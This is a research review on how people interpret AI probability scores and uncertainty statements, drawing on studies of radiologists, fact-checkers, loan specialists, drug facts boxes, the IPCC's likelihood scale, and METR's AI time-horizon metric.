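Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is as likely as not to have pneumonia, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common with pneumonia as without it. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If an AI detects only the same shadow, its report also has a likelihood ratio of 4, but it adds no information because the radiologist has already counted the shadow. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If 80% of such patients really have pneumonia, the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18.

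Here the radiologist is too extreme but has moved in the right direction. Overlap can also send a judgment the wrong way, as this table of 1,000 imaginary patients shows:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, AI's probability is 30% | 20 | 40 |
| Shadow, AI's probability is higher | 60 | 0 |
| Shadow, AI's probability is lower | 0 | 40 |
| No shadow, AI's probability is 30% | 0 | 7 |
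| No shadow, AI's probability is something else | 20 | 813 |

The AI's 30% score is well calibrated, because 20 of the 67 patients who receive it have pneumonia. The average patient's risk is 10%, so the score on its own is evidence of pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. A radiologist who has seen a shadow starts at 50%, since half of the 160 patients with shadows have pneumonia. Treating the score as independent evidence would raise that estimate to 79%. But only a third of the patients with both a shadow and a 30% score have pneumonia, because the AI gives most patients with a shadow and pneumonia a higher score. The score should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate to 33%. A radiologist who gave the score only the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would still raise the estimate to about 59%.

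The researchers estimate that radiologists who made this mistake would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's probability increased the average distance between the radiologists' assessments and the specialists' verdict by 0.042. The overall average distance was 0.22.

An official can make the same mistake when a developer's rating, an auditor's letter and a newspaper article all agree. If the auditor only reviewed the developer's own tests and the journalist read the auditor's letter, the official has only one piece of evidence.

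The chest X-ray experiment used an AI from 2019, and other studies of doctors are more encouraging. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that AI support made radiologists more accurate and better calibrated. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs in their daily work. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply after its introduction, which could mean that they learned when it was right or that they stopped questioning it. Training in radiology seems to give some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), doctors who were not radiologists depended more on the AI and were more vulnerable to its errors.

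### How much of a score to show

If people combine a score badly with their own knowledge, showing them less of it might help. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025; method detailed in the January 2026 version) developed a way to work out how much to show. It relies on one quantity, V(x), the probability that a person gets a case right after seeing an AI probability of x. Because V measures how accurately people use a score, a designer doesn't need to know whether they are biased, lazy or badly informed.

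The researchers estimated V by asking 1,501 Americans online to check 30 factual statements each. Participants could search the web and saw the probability, according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, that each statement was true. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, better than a coin toss. But when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people would have done better by accepting its answer. Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). The researchers predicted that people without an AI score would be right 67.3% of the time.

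The shape of V determines whether the designer should hide any information. Suppose half of a set of statements have a score of 24%, where people are right 73% of the time, and the other half have a score of 81%, where they are right 79% of the time. People who see the exact scores get 76% right on average. If the designer merges the two groups and shows the average score of about 52% for every statement, people get only about 63% right. Merging loses accuracy because V curves upwards, so full disclosure is the best policy for any case that a person decides.

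But the loss is small if the merged scores are close together. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that three bands, shown as average probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%, would give 73.2% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for exact scores. They then tested this and four other designs on new participants. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, and the three bands did about as well as the exact scores.

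In other settings V could curve differently. If a moderately informative score made people stop checking for themselves, a designer would do better to merge the middle scores and show only the extreme ones. Fact-checkers did spend about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it gave a 50% chance, but the effect was too weak to change the best policy.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which scores the designer merged to produce it. This is a reasonable approximation for fact-checkers, whose own knowledge overlapped little with GPT-4o's. The assumption would usually be wrong for radiologists who look at the same X-ray as the AI, so the researchers' advice to show everything may not apply to them.

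The lack of overlap may also explain why lay fact-checkers gained about 6 points from the AI while the radiologists gained nothing. The two groups also made different mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers gave the AI about the right weight but had too much confidence in their own judgment. Predicted accuracy was highest, at 75.1%, when the AI alone decided the cases where its confidence was high. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that if OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

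### A yes-or-no signal for loan specialists

Giving people a less detailed AI score helped more in an experiment on lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. The researchers had trained an AI on repayment records to score each application. They randomly assigned participants to see no score, the exact score, or only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Replacing an exact score with a few broad categories is called coarsening.

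Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 6 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI and 4 points more accurate than those with the exact score. They were also about 7% faster than those with the exact score. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists with the exact score and an ideal reasoner.

| Readers | Number of people | Gain from the exact score | Gain from a simpler signal |
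|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 227 | None on average | Not tested |
| Lay fact-checkers | 1,501 | 6.2 points (predicted) | 5.9 points (predicted, three bands) |
| Loan specialists | 150 | 2 points | 6 points (yes or no at 50%) |

Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant is 35% likely to repay, while the AI's score is 58%. The specialist averages the two, gets 46.5%, and denies the loan. Now suppose the specialist sees only that the score is above 50% and that such scores average 75%. The specialist's average is then 55%, and the loan is approved. Approving was the right decision because the AI's score already accounted for everything the specialist knew that helped predict repayment.

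Coarsening the score can also do harm. If the specialist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's score is 95%, averaging them gives 57.5% and an approval, but averaging with the coarse signal gives 47.5% and a denial. Coarsening helps with borderline applications but weakens the AI's influence when its score is very high or very low. It improves overall accuracy only if readers make most of their mistakes near the cutoff, as the loan specialists apparently did.

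Specialists with less time in the industry did worse without the AI but gained more from it. Men and women were equally accurate without the AI, but men gained almost four times as much with it because they were more willing to follow it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that fitting the signal to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

The loan specialists had nothing to add to the AI's score, so letting the AI decide alone would have produced better decisions than every version of the experiment. Coarsening the score was useful because the researchers wanted to keep a person in charge, as laws and employers often require. The fact-checkers did have information the AI lacked, and a yes-or-no signal would have withheld information they could use. Regulators are probably more like the fact-checkers, since they may have seen other developers' reports or confidential incident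 data.

### Scores with too much or too little confidence

All of this assumes that the score is calibrated, and people often don't notice when it isn't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the AI's stated confidence averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised that its confidence was off.

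Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people, who learned whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident and got feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but the group's accuracy didn't significantly improve. Participants trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of the correct ones. An ideal reader would only have adjusted the confidence figure by about ten points. People can therefore understand a qualifier but fail to apply it correctly to the headline figure.

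Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found an even larger difference in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points when the AI's right answers were labelled high confidence and its wrong answers low, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed.

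The 20 points are an overestimate of what real confidence scores can do. When a calibrated AI reports 80% confidence, it is still wrong one time in five, but the labels in the matching cases identified every right and wrong answer. Each participant saw eight matching labels and seven reversed ones, so overall a label was barely more reliable than a coin toss. The study is better evidence that people follow labels. When the AI was right but showed low confidence, participants whose first answer was wrong ended with a wrong answer about six times as often as a right one.

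Miscalibrated AI may still be useful for teaching. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment from November 2026 in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and were then tested without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

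Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with calibration error falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups. The novices were right about 70% of the time but gave extreme probabilities in almost half of their judgments. The AI was accurate enough to justify near-certainty, but the novices weren't, and those who saw the cautious probabilities learned to be less sure. The experiment measured what people learned for later judgments, not how well they decided while using the AI, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. It suggests that readers of a very confident report could learn to be more certain than their own knowledge justifies.

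Uncertainty information can help when it is reasonably accurate. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people online to identify plants and animals in photographs. Everyone saw an AI's ranked list of labels, and about half also saw the probability of each label. The people who saw probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, and weren't significantly more confident. People who said they knew more about plants or animals became less confident when they saw the probabilities, which the researchers considered appropriate.

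This is the best support here for giving knowledgeable readers the numbers, but it is modest. The participants rated their own knowledge, and few were likely to be experts. Even with the probabilities, they did slightly worse than the AI's first choice alone (59%).

### Who draws the lines

A drawback of coarsening is that someone has to decide where one category ends and the next begins. In the loan experiment, specialists were less accurate with the cutoff at 30% or 70% than at 50%, although they saw the same kind of signal.

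The 50% line worked because participants lost exactly as much by wrongly approving a loan as by wrongly denying one. In real decisions, the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. In the example at the start of this report, the harm from approving an unsafe model was three times the benefit of approving a safe one, so approval made sense only if the model was at least 75% likely to be safe. Learning that the probability was "above 50%" would not tell that official what to do. Whoever sets the line therefore also decides how bad one mistake is compared with the other, which is as much a political judgment as a technical one.

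Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory assumes that the person who sets the cutoff wants the same outcome as the reader and announces the rule in advance. A developer that rates its own model may do neither. It could see a result of 52% and then decide that the safest category starts at 50%. None of these experiments tested a cutoff set by someone with a stake in the result, so they can't show how much harm this would do.

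Losing information matters less if the categories are well chosen. Using three bands barely hurt fact-checkers' performance, but the researchers had chosen those bands using data from 1,501 people doing the same task, and nobody has such data on regulators. The bands also came with numbers, so the result doesn't support replacing numbers with words such as "low".

Developers could remove most of the danger by publishing the cut-offs before running the tests and printing the exact result next to the category. The exact result might bring back some of the errors that showing only the category prevents, and these experiments did not test the two together. But an official who can see that a model scored 52% against a cut-off of 50% can at least question the cut-off.

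## Drug facts boxes and the IPCC's probability words

The loan specialists saw either an exact score or a category, not both. Researchers in medicine and climate science have tested showing words and numbers together, along with other ways of presenting figures to non-experts. Their experiments are the best evidence that extra information can improve a judgment if the page is well designed.

### The drug facts box

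Prescription drug advertisements in American magazines usually have a glossy page followed by a page with the "brief summary" of risks. Neither page has to give figures on how well the drug works. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, explain that the FDA's rules require a statement about "effectiveness", but the agency takes this to mean what the drug is for. They and their colleagues found that only 13% of the advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any data on benefits.

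Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, designed a one-page table to fill this gap. Each row is an outcome, and the columns show how often it happened to people who took the drug and to people who didn't. The figures come mainly from the FDA's reviews, which contain the trial data but typically run to hundreds of pages.

The box for Abilify, taken with another antidepressant, shows that patients improved 3 points more on a 60-point scale than patients on a placebo. For every 100 patients, 11 more had a clinically important response, 21 more had akathisia (a severe restlessness) and 4 more gained a lot of weight. The magazine advertisement lists akathisia with nausea, headache and dizziness. Mixed lists of this kind made drugs seem safer in the dilution experiments.

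The box gives each risk with and without the drug because a relative figure can mislead. Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advertisement claiming that the cholesterol drug Lipitor cuts the risk of stroke "by nearly half". That was true, but the risk over four years fell only from 2.8% to 1.5%, meaning 13 fewer people in every 1,000 had a stroke.

In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials of the box with people from across the United States. Wiencke describes them in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In the first, people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better. The drugs had invented names but real data. In the second, the advertisements were for two drugs that prevent heart disease. In each trial, one group got drug facts boxes and the other got the standard brief summaries. According to the registry entry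 for the second trial, Veeva's *The drug facts box helping consumers understand drugs for risk reduction*, the box replaced the advertisement's second page, so readers did not get an extra page.

| Result | Drug facts box | Brief summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew how much a statin cut the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

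The heartburn trial had 231 participants, so the 37-point gap in the first row has a margin of error of about 12 points. In the heart trial, 65% of the people without the box overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are much larger than almost any others in this report, but the comparison favored the table because readers of the brief summary had no figures for benefit and could only guess from the advertisement. The trials show that most people can read a small table of percentages and use it to choose, which the FDA had doubted, but they don't show that a table is better than clear prose containing the same numbers. Schwartz and Woloshin declared a financial interest as founders and shareholders of a company called Informulary.

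They later ran two more national trials, each with 2,944 people, to test particular features of the box. In one, percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better, so the researchers removed the frequencies. The other tested brief explanations, which are qualifiers in the sense used here. One explanation covered surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as cholesterol levels that stand in for what patients care about. Of the people given it, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of the others. An explanation about the safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%.

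A short qualifier can therefore change what people do. Each of these qualifiers applied directly to the choice the reader was making. A general warning about the limits of clinical trials would have left readers to work out which drug it counted against.

### What regulators did with the box

An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended that the agency require a drug facts box in print advertisements and package inserts. In 2010 a section of the Affordable Care Act, *Presentation of Prescription Drug Benefit and Risk Information*, required the government to determine whether a standardized summary, "such as a table or drug facts box", would improve health care decisions. The FDA then said it needed another three to five years to study the evidence, a delay that Schwartz and Woloshin criticised in 2013.

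The box is still not standard. According to Markell, Odouard and colleagues (2024) in *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs*, the FDA recommends that advertisements give numbers for benefits and risks but does not require them to highlight severe risks. In *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (July 2026), Wang, Davis and colleagues, including Woloshin, were still urging regulators to present benefits and harms side by side.

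Wang and colleagues also describe how short documents leave out qualifiers that appear in longer ones. FDA reviewers now fill in a table of benefits, risks and uncertainties for each drug, but most of this never reaches the label that doctors read. Labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that the reviewers had considered important. Drug companies write the first draft of the label, and the FDA reviews and approves it.

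### Probability words in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, states many of its conclusions in words such as "very likely". Its authors choose these words from a fixed scale:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
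| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

Words let authors who disagree about the exact probability agree on a sentence, and they avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supports. But the scale works only if readers know it, and Verma, Howgego and Padma report that the definitions typically appear in a separate appendix. The ranges also overlap. An event with a 95% probability is both "very likely" and "likely", because "likely" has no upper limit.

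Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how people read the IPCC's probability words. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

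One group saw only the sentences. A second group could also open the IPCC's scale at any time by clicking a button. The other two groups saw a range beside each probability word. One saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

This table shows the median estimate for four of the phrases. The "word only" column combines the first two groups, and the last column combines the two groups that saw a range in the sentence.

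| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Word only | Range printed beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. All the errors were towards the middle of the probability scale, as in the dilution experiments. Here, though, there is a right answer, because the researchers asked what the IPCC meant, and its scale defines the terms.

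Printing the IPCC's range in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%. It also made people less likely to rank the phrases in the wrong order. The clickable scale helped only a little. Of the ranges given by people who had it, 14% fell entirely within the IPCC's limits, compared with 6% for people who saw only the sentences.

A gap this size could change a decision. In the example at the start of this report, the official should approve a model only if it is at least 75% likely to be safe. Suppose a report uses the IPCC's scale and describes a model as "very unlikely" to be unsafe. The phrase means a probability under 10%, so approval is worth at least 0.6. An official who reads it as 33% would value approval at 0.67 − 0.99, or −0.32, and hold the model back. An official who reads it as 17%, as people did when they saw the range, would value approval at 0.83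 − 0.51, or 0.32, and approve the model. Anthropic's "very low" is harder to interpret than the IPCC's phrase because it has no range at all.

Budescu and colleagues had reworded four of the sentences to balance the phrases, which produced some double negatives, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes ... will not continue". These might have confused people, but they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

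*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, surveyed more than 10,000 people in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. Laypeople again interpreted the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the researchers recommended using words and numbers together.

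In the first study, people who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves, and more of these fell within the IPCC's limits (39% against 22%). Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a narrow range can be further off and still fall inside the limits. But people did respond to the width of the range, so authors can use it to show how precise their evidence is. At an IPCC meeting in Oslo, Budescu (2016) proposed giving authors a default range for each word, which they could narrow if the data allowed, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)".

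Even with the range in the sentence, two in five estimates were outside the IPCC's limits. These readers may have skipped the numbers, or they may have assumed that the authors were less sure than they claimed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Organisations often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

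In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 when people saw only the number, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

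Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four experiments they had run online. The effect sizes (d) below compare each format with giving the number alone:

| Judgment | Range in numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range was probably less damaging because it shows how large the error could be. In the unemployment example, the true figure is within about 5% of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess how far off it might be. The word "estimated" did not make people think the number was any less certain.

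A small loss of trust in the number may not be a problem, since someone who had assumed that the unemployment figure was exact ought to trust it a little less after seeing the range. Losing trust in the source would be more serious for a regulator or a developer, but numerical ranges caused almost no such loss. Stating uncertainty never significantly increased trust either, so organisations can't expect to gain trust by doing it.

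The results were similar in more realistic conditions. In a preregistered experiment on migration with a nationally representative UK sample, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in general but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. The final experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The readers in this experiment had volunteered for the survey and already had a high opinion of the statisticians.

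In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. People seem to have noticed the range without judging whether it was wide. Budescu's participants did respond to the width, perhaps because most people know that probabilities run from 0% to 100%, while few know the normal margin of error for a count of the unemployed.

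All these experiments concerned facts about the present or the past, and the uncertainty came mostly from measurement. The main uncertainty in an AI risk report is about the future, and about whether the developer's tests would have detected a danger. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test this kind, which they call indirect uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) continued the research with 10,519 people in several countries, using COVID-19 statistics. Summing up work in this area, Wang and colleagues say that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly reduce trust in a particular number but may not harm trust in its source.

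### Which features did the work

These formats put the qualifier next to the figure it qualifies and in the same unit. The drug facts box also shows a comparison, such as the result without the drug, and leaves out less important items. Researchers have tested some of these features individually, but others only in combination.

The experiment on the IPCC's words is the closest test of placement. Some people had to click to see the ranges, and others saw them in the sentence. But in the main comparison, the researchers combined the people who could click with those who had no scale at all, and the people who saw the IPCC's ranges with those who saw narrower ones. The fall from 53% to 41% therefore reflects both placement and some additional information.

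The best test of the table layout is Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a preregistered trial that gave 2,305 UK residents the same information about a medical treatment in either a table or prose. The table improved comprehension (d = 0.39) and slightly improved what people remembered six weeks later (d = 0.12). According to the Winton Centre's *Putting information into a 'fact box' format helps people understand*, the table helped people at every level of education and numeracy. Earlier results were mixed. In the three comparisons of tables with text listed in a systematic review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, the table was clearly better in one (85% correct against 72%) and made no significant difference in the other two.

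Layout can therefore explain only a small part of the success of the 2009 trials. The gap between the 70% and the 8% of people who knew that a heartburn drug was much better corresponds to a d of about 1.9, roughly five times the effect of the table in Brick and colleagues' experiment. The two studies measured different things, but most of the gain in 2009 probably came from giving people the benefit figures at all.

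None of these experiments isolated the effect of using a single unit. The trial that removed frequencies from the box instead tested whether readers need the same number twice. The comparison column hasn't been tested alone either, since people who saw it in 2009 also got the benefit data. The indirect evidence for the column is reasonable. Readers couldn't tell a wide unemployment range from a narrow one, and a figure for the normal range would have given them something to compare it with.

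Some studies have separately tested leaving out weaker items. Sivanathan and Kakkar found dilution even with a one-page facts box for Abilify, so a good layout doesn't prevent it. The systematic review also found that people generally understood displays better when there was less information in them. For example, diagrams of two treatments were easier to understand than diagrams of four. But a patient who sees only two treatments may never learn about the best one.

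Someone therefore has to choose what goes into the box. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook to make these choices consistent, and seven FDA reviewers tested it in 2007 by drafting boxes. Schwartz and Woloshin hoped FDA reviewers would eventually write a box for every new drug, which would take the choice away from the company selling it. As a further safeguard, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the table's rows fixed and leaving a cell visibly empty when there is no evidence for it. They think this could make a source more credible, but they cite no experiment that has tried it.

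## METR's time horizon as a headline figure

METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, is best known for a graph that plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that METR predicts a model will complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Unlike Anthropic's "very low", a time horizon is a number published with an error range and an explanation, but people have still misread it.

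Regulators are likely to come across this figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* compared the graph to Moore's law. It also says the graph helped start a campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. The graph is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

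### From timed engineers to one number

METR describes its method on the page where it publishes the graph, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

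An AI model then attempts every task several times, usually between six and eight. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR summarises this pattern with a logistic curve. If a task takes people time t, the curve gives the model's probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. The probability of success is 1/2 when the task length t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β, so a β of 1 halves them.

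Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which METR set out in a METR technical note in March 2026:

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h when β is small.

### The same model at 50% and at 80%

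In February 2026, the time horizon figures in circulation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The first is 13.8 times the second, which implies a β of about 0.53 (log 4 / log 13.8).

Those figures are out of date because METR corrected a mistake in its calculation on 3 March. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and lowered Opus 4.6's by 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. The technical note implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so β is now about 0.6.

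The gap is still about tenfold. Someone who hears "12 hours" might expect the model to be dependable on a two-hour job, but the curve gives it only about a 75% chance. The choice of success rate also changes how fast progress looks. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong. Opus 4.6 therefore improved on GPT-5 about fivefold at 50% but less than threefold at 80%. (This comparison is rough, because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements.)

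Some of the gap comes from the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's results strictly better, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

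METR does not publish horizons for very high success rates. Putting 99% into the formula with February's figures gives about nine seconds, but this number means little. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors, wrote in a January 2026 METR note that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. He added that if faulty tasks kept every model below 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

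The 50% figure is also easy to misread as a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to hand over a particular task can't learn from the horizon which group it belongs to.

### How wide the error bars are

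METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated this interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and recalculating the horizon for each sample. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks. In late January METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

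Opus 4.6 then did well enough to make the interval wide again. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of any task in the set, since none is longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

In the technical note METR also recalculated the horizon under other reasonable assumptions. Some of the effects in this table are METR's estimates for recent models in general, applied here to Opus 4.6:

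| How the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was calculated | Result |
|---|---|
| Figure in circulation in February 2026 | 14 h 30 min |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| No task counted as longer than eight hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Rough allowance for errors in task lengths | About 8 h |
| Lowest of several other reasonable curves | About 8 h |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |

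Errors in task lengths matter because METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest-looking tasks most. The figure for private tasks is low because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. All these results fall inside the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

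The long-run trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts that METR leaves out. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

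Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the graph mean equal progress, though they don't dispute the exponential growth. They found that AI models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Kwa thinks the important result was always the trend, with horizons doubling every six to seven months, rather than any model's exact horizon. But when a new model comes out, people quote its horizon.

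### What people took the number to mean

Kwa wrote his January note because he often saw people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. A five-hour horizon refers to five hours of human labour, but some people misread it to mean that an AI can work alone for five hours. When AI models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

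Another mistake is to apply the figure to every kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's menus, are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Kwa also warned against giving an AI every job shorter than its time horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

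METR also notes on its own page that the people it timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

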